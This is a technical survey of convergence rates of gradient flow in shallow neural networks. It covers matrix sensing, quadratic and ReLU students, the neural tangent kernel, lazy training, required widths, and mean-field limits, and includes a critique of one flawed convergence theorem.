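½(ab)² + ⅛(a² − b²)² = ⅛(a² + b²)².

The minima along the axes are gone, leaving a single quartic minimum at the origin, and the loss now decays as a power law from every starting point. Chen and colleagues prove that with surplus columns, the error of FGᵀ falls at least as fast as 1/t from starts near a balanced solution, and they construct a flow with exactly this rate. With noisy measurements, the error stops falling at a level proportional to the noise level times √(d/n).

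| Form | Columns | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric or asymmetric, small random start | m = m₀ | Exponential, rate independent of α |
| Symmetric, small random start | m > m₀ | T⁻² |
| Asymmetric, small unbalanced start | m > m₀ | e^(−cα²T) |
| Asymmetric with balance penalty, start near the solution | m > m₀ | T⁻² |

### Quadratic activations

A student with activation z² and output weights fixed at one computes

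(w₁·x)² + … + (wₘ·x)² = xᵀSx, with S = WWᵀ.

The quadratic network's output depends on the weights only through the d×d matrix S, so training it is a symmetric matrix sensing problem. Replacing W by WQ, for any rotation Q that mixes the neurons, leaves S unchanged. For example, the target x₁² + x₂² equals ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)², so a student network can reproduce it without copying either target neuron.

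With a quadratic activation and no surplus neurons, the exact solutions form a surface of dimension m₀(m₀−1)/2, whereas a generic activation gives isolated points. If the output weights can have both signs, the surface extends to infinity. For example, x₁² − x₂² equals (x₁ cosh s + x₂ sinh s)² − (x₁ sinh s + x₂ cosh s)² for every s. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) shows that for higher powers of z, students narrower than a certain width generically have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, apart from a few exceptional cases.

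The Hessian also has zero eigenvalues that do not belong to these surfaces. When the m₀ target neurons are linearly independent, counting the directions that leave S unchanged to first order gives

(d − m₀)(m − m₀)

slow directions. A student with ten inputs, five neurons and a three-neuron target has 50 weights and 23 zero eigenvalues. Nine belong to directions along the surface of exact solutions, and the other 14 to slow ones. Without surplus neurons there are no slow directions, and gradient flow near the solutions converges linearly. The same is true if S\*, the target's matrix, has full rank d, however many surplus neurons there are.

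Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, studied students with at least d neurons. The training loss is convex in S, and they proved that gradient flow from random weights reaches zero loss. Whether the limit is the target depends on the number of samples. For m₀ < d, they estimate that it takes

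d(m₀+1) − ½m₀(m₀+1)

samples to exclude the other solutions. With ten inputs and a three-neuron target this is 34, whatever the width of the student. Fitting a general symmetric matrix would take 55, and the saving comes from the fact that S cannot have negative eigenvalues.

They proved that the threshold is 2d samples for one target neuron and large d. Other solutions exist below the threshold with probability tending to one, while above it the target is the only solution with a probability that stays positive. For more target neurons, they estimated the threshold by counting equations, and simulations with d = 4, 8 and 16 agreed with the count. Surplus neurons reduce the number of samples needed, since a one-neuron student trained by gradient descent on the same task needs about 7d, according to numerical work they cite.

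The gain in samples comes with slower convergence. With unlimited samples, the d − m₀ eigenvalues of S that should vanish decay only as 1/t. The loss falls as t⁻² when m₀ < d and exponentially when m₀ ≥ d, and simulations with d = 8 showed both rates.

Training the output weights changes this result because it brings back an imbalance. For a neuron a(w·x)², gradient flow conserves a² − ½|w|². Consider one surplus neuron with one input and the loss ½(aw²)². If the conserved quantity is negative, a goes to zero while w does not, and the loss falls exponentially. If it is positive, w goes to zero while a does not, and the loss falls as t⁻². If it is zero, meaning the start is balanced, the loss falls as t^(−3/2). For the linear neuron with one input, the loss fell exponentially whether the conserved quantity was positive or negative.

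Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, let both widths grow in proportion to d and the number of samples in proportion to d². This is the natural scale, since for m₀ = cd the count above grows as (c − c²/2)d². They use methods from statistical physics and replace the network's measurements by Gaussian ones with the same covariance, a step they checked numerically. With weight decay, once the student's width exceeds a critical value smaller than d, gradient flow reaches the best positive semidefinite matrix, as it does for a very wide student. Below that value, it can get trapped at a higher loss. In the limit of weak weight decay, they obtain a formula for the number of samples needed for perfect recovery as a function of both widths. For training without weight decay, they only conjecture one.

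All exact solutions have the same loss, so the initialization determines which one gradient flow reaches. Because the loss depends on W only through WWᵀ, the flow has the form dW/dt = KW with a symmetric matrix K, and this velocity is perpendicular to every rotation of the neurons. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, found that training ends at the exact solution closest to the random start, and derived this from a conserved quantity in the equations for the overlaps between neurons. They also calculated the Hessian at these solutions and confirmed that it has zero eigenvalues and no negative ones.

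Most of the training time in this model passes before the student approaches any solution. With outputs averaged over the neurons, the overlap with the target grows from a tiny initial value ε as e^(8t/(m·m₀)), so the loss stays on a plateau for a time of about (m·m₀/8)·ln(1/ε). The student neurons grow independently during this phase. Once the step size is adjusted to the width, extra neurons help only because the best of many random starts is slightly better aligned with the target.

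### Small starts: better solutions, slower convergence

If a larger start speeds up the final phase, why not always start large? When there are too few samples to determine the target, the start also influences which function the network learns. Diagonal linear networks show both effects in one formula. Each input coordinate has its own pair of weights u and v, which give it the coefficient c = ½(u² − v²). All weights start at α. The substitution a = (u+v)/√2, b = (u−v)/√2 turns c into ab and the conserved product uv = α² into the imbalance a² − b² = 2α². Up to the unit of time, each coefficient then follows

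dc/dt = −√(c² + α⁴)·(slope of the loss in c).

With many samples, a coefficient whose target is zero decays as e^(−α²t), while one with target c\* converges at the rate √(c\*² + α⁴). A small initialization therefore mainly slows the coefficients whose target is zero.

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed the case with fewer samples than coordinates. Without weight decay, gradient flow converges to the coefficients that fit the data with the smallest value of

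α² Σᵢ J(cᵢ/α²), where J(z) = z·sinh⁻¹(z) − √(1+z²) + 1.

For large α this is close to a sum of squares, which spreads the fit over many coefficients. For small α it is close to a multiple of the sum of absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. If the target is sparse, a smaller initialization gives a lower test error. The training loss falls as e^(−2γt), and γ increases with α, so for sparse targets the initialization that generalizes best also trains slowest, even after the initial plateau.

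In simulations with 500 coordinates, a tenth of them nonzero in the target, and half as many samples as coordinates, both predictions matched closely. On gene-expression data, with 100 samples and 200 features, the measured rates differed from the predicted ones but still rose with α. The derivation of the rates is heuristic. The rigorous theorem covers a slightly modified network over finite times, so it does not cover the final decay. With weight decay, some coefficients converge arbitrarily slowly and the loss falls more slowly than any exponential.

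The matrix-completion experiments on the optimistic sample size fit the same pattern, but they did not measure speed.

### What carries over to ReLU neurons

Because of their rescaling symmetry, ReLU neurons also keep their imbalance aₖ² − |wₖ|² constant under gradient flow. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) reports a test on a three-layer ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, trained with small steps from small initial weights. The difference between the layers' squared norms stayed small, and their ratio came close to 1. Training from small weights thus ends with almost balanced layers, because the weights grow while the imbalance does not.

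The imbalance also controls how fast a neuron can turn. Let μ = |a||w| be its strength and δ = a² − |w|². The product aw moves perpendicular to w at a speed proportional to

a² = ½(δ + √(δ² + 4μ²)).

For μ = 1, a balanced neuron has a² = 1, while one with δ = −100 has a² ≈ 0.01 and turns a hundred times more slowly. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) trained wide ReLU students on a narrow ReLU target and varied δ. With small initial weights and positive δ, the students' neurons aligned closely with the target's and test loss was lowest. With negative δ, the neurons did not align at all.

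Kunin and colleagues found that linear networks, by contrast, learn features quickly only from balanced initializations. One reason is that the speed at which a linear neuron corrects errors on the samples depends on a²I + wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. When a² dominates, turning w hardly changes this matrix, so training stays close to that of a fixed linear model. In a ReLU network, turning w also changes which samples activate the neuron.

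The off-diagonal part of the conserved matrix does not carry over to ReLU networks. Two ReLU neurons are active on different inputs, so no conserved quantity relates their weights, and they can split a target neuron even from an unbalanced start. On such a solution, a large imbalance speeds up the descent without changing the exponent of its power law. The two neurons in the cubic valley each have strength ½. Raising their imbalance from 0 to 4 raises a² from 0.5 to about 4.1. The loss still falls as t⁻³, but at a given late time it is about 540 times smaller. The largest curvature also grows about fourfold, so gradient descent must take shorter steps, and after the same number of steps the loss is only about eight times smaller.

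Convergence is fast when a surplus neuron becomes idle with input weights that do not point along any target neuron. Negative δ favours this because neurons with negative δ turn slowly and lose their output weight before they turn far. But it also slows the turning of the neurons that must learn the target. An initialization that suits both kinds of neuron would need different imbalances for each, as in the Gaussian ReLU model described earlier.

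## Networks with more parameters than samples

Gradient flow is slow near split neurons because part of the remaining error changes only to second order in the weights. When the parameters outnumber the samples, the Jacobian J of the outputs on the samples can have rank n, the number of samples, so a small change in the weights can correct any combination of errors to first order. If the smallest singular value of J stays above a positive constant along the whole path, the loss falls exponentially.

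### The eigenvalue estimate

The residuals r change at the rate J·dθ/dt, and gradient flow moves the weights with velocity −2Jᵀr. Hence

dr/dt = −2JJᵀr and, since L = |r|², dL/dt = −4rᵀJJᵀr.

Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at least λ everywhere on the path. Then dL/dt ≤ −4λL, and so

L(t) ≤ L(0)·e^(−4λt).

For a loss with a factor ½ in front, the exponent is −2λt. Because |∇L|² = 4rᵀJJᵀr, the assumption implies the PL inequality along the path. It concerns only an n×n matrix, whose entry for samples i and j is

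Σₖ [σ(wₖ·xᵢ)σ(wₖ·xⱼ) + aₖ²σ′(wₖ·xᵢ)σ′(wₖ·xⱼ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)].

This entry determines how much a gradient step on sample j changes the output at sample i. The rank of JJᵀ is at most (d+1)m, so λ can be positive only if the student has at least as many parameters as there are samples.

A positive λ is sufficient for a linear rate but not necessary. In the running example with five samples, J has rank 4 on the planes with an idle neuron, so JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue there. The flow still converges linearly because the errors late in training lie almost entirely in the four-dimensional column space of J, where the flow can reduce them.

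### Why the kernel of a wide student hardly changes

The smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is much easier to bound at the start of training than along the whole path. The matrix JJᵀ at initialization is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the kernel keeps its initial value for any finite training time if every hidden layer is infinitely wide and the activation is smooth. The student then trains like a linear model with fixed features.

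Suppose the student's output carries a factor 1/√m and all weights start at a size of order one. Each entry of JJᵀ is then an average over m random neurons, so it is close to its expected value when m is large. Changing every neuron by order 1/√m is enough to change the output by order one, since each of the m neurons contributes order 1/m. Such small changes to the neurons barely affect the derivatives in J, and JJᵀ changes only by order 1/√m.

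In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin give a general method for proving that gradient descent converges. They bound the second derivatives of the network's output in a ball around the random start, which limits how far the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel can fall there. If the PL inequality holds in a large enough ball, the ball contains a zero-loss solution and gradient descent converges to it exponentially.

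A large output scale, like great width, can keep the kernel nearly constant during training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* for almost any model whose initial output is close to zero. For example, the model α(θ² − 1), with output scale α and a single weight θ that starts at 1, has the kernel 4α²θ². Fitting one sample with label 1 moves θ² from 1 to 1 + 1/α, so the kernel doubles when α = 1 but grows by 1% when α = 100.

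Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the model behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. They proved that if J has rank n at initialization and α exceeds a threshold, the loss falls exponentially to zero and the weights move a distance of order 1/α. The threshold grows with the size of the labels and with how fast J changes, and rises steeply as the smallest singular value of J shrinks. When there are too many samples for J to have rank n, lazy training can still converge exponentially, but generally to a local minimum with positive loss.

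For ReLU student networks, large initial weights have the same effect as a large output scale, because multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c².

### How much width the proofs need

An early theorem in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) shows where the width requirement comes from. The student network has m ReLU neurons, Gaussian input weights, output weights fixed at random signs and an output factor of 1/√m. The inputs have length one, and the loss has a factor of ½. The kernel entry for samples i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ times the share of neurons that are active on both. The smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel, but it is small if some are nearly parallel. For two inputs, λ₀ is about 0.003 if they are one degree apart and 0.5 if they are orthogonal.

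The proof combines two bounds:

- As long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the errors shrink exponentially, so each neuron moves a total distance of at most order n/(λ₀√m).
- As long as each neuron moves less than a distance of order λ₀/n², few neurons switch on or off at any sample, so the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.

Each bound assumes the other, but both hold at the start with a margin. If a neuron reached the permitted distance, the first bound, applied up to that moment, would imply that it had moved less. The argument works when n/(λ₀√m) is smaller than λ₀/n², which requires a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. The loss then falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t), a rate that does not depend on the width. For 100 orthogonal inputs, n⁶/λ₀⁴ is 1.6×10¹³, not including constant factors.

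Du and colleagues also trained student networks on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, their neurons moved less, and fewer neurons switched on or off.

Later proofs reduced the required width. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed under mild assumptions on the inputs that md of order n² is enough. For 1,000 samples and 100 input dimensions, this is about 10,000 neurons, or a million parameters. *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets* (2022) cites a 2021 result, where the number of neurons grows more slowly than n², as the smallest known width for regression at the time. For classification with the logistic loss, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) credits Ji and Telgarsky with a proof for a width that grows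 only as a power of a logarithm.

A student needs only about n/(d+1) neurons to have as many parameters as samples. Du and colleagues and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require far larger widths for regression, and explicit constants can widen the gap further. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a theorem of this kind in the proof-checking language Lean, for tanh students with fixed biases and both layers trained. Neurons start in pairs with opposite output weights, so the initial output is zero. The required width is of order n⁴/λ₀⁴. For 16 samples with eight inputs, where λ₀ is about 0.05 to 0.07, this is between 2.5×10¹⁵ and 5.4×10¹⁵ neurons, although two neurons are enough to have more parameters than samples. The proof uses almost all of this width to keep the kernel from drifting during training. Making the initial kernel close to its expected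 value takes only about 2×10⁸ neurons.

### A theorem for any network with enough parameters

*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, September 2025) contains a theorem that would remove the width requirement. It requires only that there be at least as many parameters as samples times outputs, and that the initial weights and the inputs come from distributions with a density. Its conclusion is that gradient flow converges linearly with probability one. The theorem covers many kinds of deep networks with ReLU, sigmoid or leaky ReLU activations (leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs).

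The parameter settings at which JJᵀ is singular are roots of certain determinants, which are polynomials on each piece of parameter space, and Jakhmola concludes from this that the settings have measure zero. Gradient flow maps sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero, so at any given time the kernel JJᵀ is positive definite with probability one. For a fixed end time T, λ₀ is the minimum of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue over the interval from 0 to T. By the eigenvalue estimate, the loss on that interval is at most L(0)e^(−2λ₀t).

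Here λ₀ depends on T and can shrink to zero as T grows. For example, a loss that falls as (1+t)⁻² satisfies such a bound on every interval [0, T] with exponential rate 2·ln(1+T)/T, which is 0.014 for T = 1,000 and 0.00003 for T = 1,000,000. A loss that converges to a positive value can also satisfy the bounds. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the loss converges at a linear rate as t → ∞, or that it converges to zero.

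In the running example, the student has six parameters and there are five samples, so it meets the parameter condition. But flows that start near the line of split solutions approach it as t⁻², because J has rank 3 on the line, so the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ tends to zero. The theorem does not cover the exponential activation, but it does cover sigmoid neurons, and the same calculation applies to them.

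The step from "at any given time" to "at all times" also has a gap. For example, a point that starts at a random position between −1 and 0 and moves right at unit speed is certain to pass through 0, even though its probability of being there at any given time is zero. By Liu, Zhu and Belkin's count, the singular settings typically form a set whose dimension is p − n + 1 lower than that of the parameter space, where p is the number of parameters. When p = n, this set is a hypersurface, and a path can cross it. When p > n, a typical path misses the set if it has this dimension.

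The singular settings can also fill regions of parameter space. If the student's neurons are leaky ReLUs with biases and all of them are active on every sample, the student computes an affine function on the samples, and J has rank at most d + 1. A flow that starts close to the best affine fit, with all neurons active, converges to that fit, where the loss is positive unless the labels are an affine function of the inputs. These starting points form an open set, so a Gaussian initialization lands in it with positive probability, however many parameters the student has.

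For ReLU, Jakhmola takes the limit of leaky ReLU networks and compares their kernel matrix with that of a network without an activation function. Jakhmola claims that each entry of the leaky ReLU matrix is at least as large as the corresponding entry of the linear one, and infers the same inequality for rᵀJJᵀr. Both steps are wrong. A leaky ReLU neuron's output and slope are never larger in absolute value than those of a linear neuron with the same weights. For a two-layer student, the diagonal entries of the leaky ReLU matrix are therefore at most those of the linear one, and smaller when some neurons are inactive. An entry-by-entry inequality also doesn't imply the inequality for rᵀJJᵀr. The 2×2 matrix with all entries 1 is at least as large as the identity in every entry, but for r = (1, −1) its quadratic form is 0 and the identity's is 2. The proof for sigmoid relies on the same kind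 of comparison. For ReLU, the conclusion is also false. With a single sample, all m neurons are inactive with probability 2^(−m), and then the gradient is zero and the loss never falls.

Jakhmola trained leaky ReLU networks with several hidden layers on 1,000 samples with random labels. The loss curves came closer to an exponential as the number of parameters grew. Each run had 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵, for a total flow time of 0.1, so the curves give little information about the limiting rate.

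### Order log n neurons for nearly uncorrelated inputs

In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) bound the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ along the path without requiring a constant kernel, and the neurons can move freely. Their ReLU network averages its neurons' outputs, both layers train, and the loss is half the mean squared error. They run gradient flow m times faster, as Zhang and Peyré do for linear networks.

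The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the inputs must be nearly uncorrelated, meaning that the matrix of inner products between different inputs has a norm below a bound of order 1/√n. Random inputs satisfy this with high probability when d is at least of order n². Second, each neuron's output weight must start at least as large in magnitude as its input weight vector, |aₖ| ≥ |wₖ|. Gradient flow conserves aₖ² − |wₖ|² for ReLU neurons, so the output weights then never change sign.

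Under these assumptions, 4·ln(n/ε) neurons are enough for the loss to reach zero with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the scale of the initial weights. For 1,000 samples and ε = 0.05, this is 40 neurons. The student still has on the order of n²·log n parameters, because its inputs have dimension n².

Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the error on a sample keeps shrinking as long as some neuron is active on it. A neuron is suitable for a sample if it is active there and its output weight has the label's sign. If the student's output on the sample is zero or has the wrong sign, the strongest response among the suitable neurons grows. If the output has the right sign, at least one neuron must be suitable. So a sample that starts with a suitable neuron always has one. A random neuron is suitable for a given sample with probability ¼, so with n samples and m neurons, the chance that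 some sample has none is at most n(3/4)ᵐ. A number of neurons of order log n therefore suffices with high probability. For orthogonal inputs, this order is also necessary, because a sample without a suitable neuron is never fitted.

The guaranteed rate is of order 1/n because the loss is an average over n samples, so each sample's error contributes 1/n of the gradient. For orthogonal inputs, specially chosen initial weights can give a rate of any order between 1/n and the upper bound of 1/√n.

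During training, the rate can rise from 1/n to 1/√n because the weights grow. Suppose one balanced neuron must fit k orthonormal samples with labels of size one. Its squared weight |w|² must grow from order one to m√k, and the rate is of order |w|²/(nm). For a one-neuron student and 10,000 such samples, |w|² rises to 100 and the rate rises from about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². When each neuron has its own group of samples, the error of a group stays nearly constant for about √(nm)·ln(nm)/(4D), where D is the root-mean-square label in the group, and then drops. The ratio of the drop's duration to this waiting time shrinks as 1/ln n, so the drop looks abrupt only for very large n.

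The experiments included cases the theorem does not cover. With 100 inputs and about 39 neurons, training almost always reached zero loss with up to 2,900 samples and almost never did with 3,100 or more. The failed runs ended at about 0.6% of the initial loss, which corresponds to fitting all samples except one. The student has 3,939 parameters, so it still meets Jakhmola's parameter condition at 3,100 samples. For a fixed number of neurons, the number of samples at which training began to fail grew in proportion to d, which suggests that the requirement d ≥ n² is far too strict. That number grew less than proportionally with m.

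The evidence that the rate on orthogonal inputs is typically of order 1/√n comes from 500 student networks with input dimension 2,000 and between 1,000 and 2,000 samples. Dana and colleagues conjecture that random initial weights give a rate of this order with high probability, and that slower rates are exceptional.

They also constructed an example in which training fails when the output weights start small. Two neurons are both active on two orthogonal samples, whose labels have opposite signs and unequal sizes. The sample with the larger label drives both output weights to the sign of that label. Both neurons then turn away from the other sample until neither is active on it, so its error remains.

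### Fitting the samples without finding the target

None of these theorems concerns the target. Du and colleagues' theorem holds for any bounded labels, even random ones, so we cannot infer the student's errors on new inputs from the exponential decay of the training loss.

The estimate makes recovery of the target unlikely for students with a generic smooth activation and more neurons than the target. If JJᵀ is positive definite at an exact solution, inexact solutions make up almost all of the zero-loss surface around it, unless n equals the codimension of the branch of exact solutions. A typical flow that ends nearby therefore does not recover the target. For a student with 50 neurons, ten inputs and a three-neuron target, J has rank at most 287 at any exact solution. With 288 to 550 samples, JJᵀ is therefore singular at every exact solution, so a flow along which its smallest eigenvalue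 stays above a positive constant never recovers the target.

If the kernel stays constant, as in lazy training, the function the student adds to its initial output is a weighted sum of n fixed functions, one per sample. These functions depend on the student's random initial neurons, not on the target's neurons. The student's neurons do not turn towards the target's during training. Among 10,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given target neuron is typically about 67 degrees away.

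Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU student networks on a three-neuron target and varied the size of the initial weights. In two dimensions, the students' neurons aligned with the target's when the initial weights were small. When the initial weights were large, training was lazy, meaning that the training loss fell nearly to zero while the neurons hardly moved. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the network's linear approximation around its initial weights. Convolutional networks for image classification also performed worse when their training was lazy.

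Training can also be fast when neurons align with the target, but for a different reason. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) analyses a linear target and a student with exactly the two ReLU neurons needed to represent it, so no surplus neuron slows training. With order d samples, gradient descent on both layers converges to the target at a linear rate after a short initial phase. If the samples outnumber the 2(d+1) parameters, JJᵀ is singular throughout training, and its positive eigenvalues determine the rate.

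General guarantees are weaker when the neurons move during training. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that gradient descent comes close to a point with zero gradient, with a step size that need not shrink with the width. It also proves that every such point outside an exceptional set is a global minimum. But gradient descent only gets near such a point, and the theorem does not rule out that this point is in the exceptional set.

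## The infinite-width limit

Wide students train lazily when their output is scaled by 1/√m. When it is scaled by 1/m instead, the neurons must move by an amount of order one however many there are, so they can turn towards the target's neurons. As m grows, such a student approaches its mean-field limit, a probability distribution over neurons.

### The student as a distribution of neurons

The output (1/m)Σₖ aₖσ(wₖ·x) depends only on the share of neurons at each point (a, w). Write μ for this distribution. The output and the loss are then

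g(μ, x) = ∫ aσ(w·x) dμ(a, w) and F(μ) = ½E(g(μ, x) − f*(x))²,

where E averages over the samples or over a distribution of inputs. A student of width m corresponds to m points of mass 1/m, and a smooth density to infinitely many neurons.

Mixing two distributions mixes their outputs in the same proportions, so F is convex in μ, although the loss is not convex in the weights. For example, the tanh neurons (1, w̄) and (−1, −w̄) both compute tanh(w̄·x). Averaging their weights gives a neuron that outputs zero, but a distribution with half its mass on each neuron still computes tanh(w̄·x).

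Adding a small mass ε at (a, w) changes the loss by εV(a, w) to first order, where

V(a, w) = E[(g(μ, x) − f*(x))·aσ(w·x)].

When gradient flow runs m times faster, each neuron moves with velocity −∇V, so μ follows

∂μ/∂t = div(μ∇V).

This is steepest descent on F if we measure the distance between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one into the other. The flow is therefore called a Wasserstein gradient flow. V changes during training because it depends on the errors of the whole student.

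Students of finite width satisfy the same equation exactly. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models using Optimal Transport*, proved that if the students' initial distributions converge to a limit as the width grows, their paths converge to the Wasserstein gradient flow that starts from that limit.

### Why convexity is not enough

Gradient flow on a convex function normally ends at a global minimum. But a Wasserstein gradient flow only transports neurons, and cannot remove mass at one point and create it at another. The simplest case is

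F(μ) = ∫ h(u) dμ(u), with h(u) = (u² − 1)² + u/4,

which is linear in μ and therefore convex. Each point moves downhill on h, independently of the others. If all the mass starts near u = 1, it ends at u ≈ 0.97, where h ≈ 0.25. Moving any share of it to u ≈ −1.03, where h ≈ −0.25, would lower F, but on the way the mass would have to cross a hill of height 1.

The same happens in a network. Suppose the target is −max(0, x), the input is standard Gaussian, and every ReLU neuron starts with a > |w|. Gradient flow conserves a² − w² for each neuron, so a stays positive. The student's output therefore stays nonnegative, and the loss never falls below ¼. If the student's output is zero, replacing a share ε of its neurons with neurons at (a, w) = (−1, 1) would lower the loss from ¼ to ¼(1−ε)², but gradient flow cannot move any neuron there because a would have to become negative.

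The flow stops when ∇V is zero at every existing neuron. A global minimum also requires V to be zero at those neurons and nonnegative everywhere else. Since V changes sign when a does, it must then be zero everywhere.

### If the flow converges, it reaches a global minimum

Chizat and Bach proved that this gap closes if the initial neurons are spread widely enough in a topological sense. For a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, there must be some r for which every continuous path from output weight a = −r to a = r passes through the support of the initial distribution. Zero output weights and input weights spread over the whole space satisfy this. For networks whose output scales as c² when all weights scale by c, the support must separate a small sphere from a large one. Neurons in every direction on a sphere between the two satisfy this. The ReLU example above violates the condition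 because a path through negative output weights avoids every neuron.

Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, Chizat and Bach proved that if the Wasserstein gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The loss of finite-width students then tends to the same minimum value as width and time go to infinity, in either order.

The proof is by contradiction. If the flow approached a distribution that is not optimal, V would be negative somewhere. A neuron in a suitable part of that region would move downhill on V, stay in the region and grow without limit. The flow deforms the set of neurons continuously, so it cannot open a hole in that set, and some neurons would remain in the region. Their growth would move the distribution away from its supposed limit.

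The theorem assumes that the flow converges, because Łojasiewicz's bound on the path length has no general counterpart for distributions. The theorem also does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, because the kink in the ReLU prevents a proper definition of the flow. Chizat and Bach instead treat a variant that replaces each input weight wᵢ by wᵢ|wᵢ| and fixes the signs of the output weights.

In their experiment with ordinary ReLU neurons and a four-neuron target, a student with five neurons failed, while students with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded. They also compared this training with fitting only the output weights of a fixed grid of neurons, which is a convex problem. The grid needed a number of neurons exponential in the dimension, whereas students with trainable input weights usually needed only slightly more neurons than the target.

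### Escape regions

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models beyond homogeneous nonlinearities* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) turns the growth argument into a general criterion. An escape region for a non-optimal distribution μ is a set of neurons that contains a small ball and for which there is a fixed η > 0 such that, as long as the student's distribution stays close to μ, V stays below −η at every neuron that started in the set.

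V is linear in the output weight, so

d(|a|²/2)/dt = −V ≥ η,

and |a|² grows by at least 2ηt. If a share p of the neurons starts in the region, the average of |a|² is at least 2ηpt. A distribution that converges in Wasserstein distance keeps this average bounded, so the flow cannot converge to μ. The share p is positive if the initial distribution covers the entire parameter space, as a Gaussian does.

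It remains to show that every non-optimal distribution has an escape region. Write V = a·G(w), where a and G(w) are vectors if the student has several outputs. Petit and colleagues give three constructions.

| Activations | Outputs | Escape region | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, tanh | One | a above a threshold and G(w) ≤ −η, or the same with both signs reversed | G has nonzero slope on the boundary; the inputs have a density |
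| GELU, SiLU, softplus (close to ReLU far from zero) | Any number | a and w both long, of comparable length, in directions where V is strongly negative | Nonzero slope of a limiting function on the boundary; the inputs have a density |
| Smooth activations, including all of the above | Any number | A tube around one input weight vector for each output direction | \|G\|² has a local maximum with negative curvature in every direction |

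The construction for sigmoid and tanh corrects a proof by Chizat and Bach, which did not control neurons with very large input weights, where the gradient vanishes. With several outputs, the output weights can change direction while the input weights move, so a neuron can leave a region defined by G alone. The tube prevents this because the curvature of |G|² pulls the input weights back to the tube's centre. This construction also works with a finite training set.

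The slope and curvature conditions must hold at every non-optimal distribution, and Petit and colleagues do not show how to verify them in advance for a given target. They also assume that the flow converges.

The framework also covers an attention layer, the part of a transformer that averages a sequence of input vectors with weights that depend on those vectors. The layer sums the outputs of several heads, which play the role of neurons. Petit and colleagues train each head's matrix of attention scores directly. Transformers instead train it as a product of two matrices, which gives gradients that violate the theorem's growth conditions. The result applies to a single layer, and for vector inputs it needs the curvature condition in the table.

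### Finite targets: the penalty sets the rate

None of these theorems gives a speed. For targets with finitely many neurons, Chizat (2019) obtained one in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent* by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the total strength of the neurons. A neuron's strength is |a||w|. His theorem describes a student by how much strength it has in each direction w/|w|. Gradient flow on both layers moves strength between directions and also makes it grow or shrink in place.

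Let U(θ) be the first-order cost of adding a unit of strength in direction θ at the optimum, with the penalty included. The theorem assumes that

- the optimum is unique and consists of finitely many neurons;
- U is zero only at their directions and curves upward there;
- the outputs of these neurons and their derivatives are linearly independent.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality then holds below some threshold loss, so the excess loss falls exponentially. The threshold and the constant do not depend on the student's width, and the result applies to both finite students and continuous distributions.

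The penalty matters because surplus neurons form a cluster around each optimal neuron. Close to the optimum, the excess loss is approximately

½bᵀ(K+H)b + ½Σᵢ sᵢ·tr(CᵢHᵢ) + (the cost U of strength far from all clusters).

The vector b holds the errors in each cluster's total strength and mean direction. The matrix K comes from the squared loss, sᵢ is the strength of optimal neuron i, and Cᵢ is the covariance of the directions within its cluster. Hᵢ is the curvature of U at that neuron, and H collects all the Hᵢ. Only the Hᵢ make the loss increase with the spread within a cluster. Without a penalty, all errors vanish at an exact solution, so U and every Hᵢ are zero. Spread then does not change the loss to second order, which causes the slow directions in finite students. For small λ, Hᵢ and the rate are both proportional to λ.

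Chizat tested this on a related problem, recovering the positions of three spikes from a blurred signal. Convergence was exponential whenever λ was positive, and faster for larger λ. With exactly three particles, the fast rate did not depend on this effect. Four particles gave the same slow behaviour as 20.

A global version of the theorem requires enough initial neurons that every direction has one nearby. Halving the distance to the nearest neuron takes about 2ᵈ times as many neurons in a d-dimensional space, or about a million times as many for d = 20. Chizat shows that this exponential growth in d is unavoidable under his assumptions, which are general enough to include the minimization of any smooth function.

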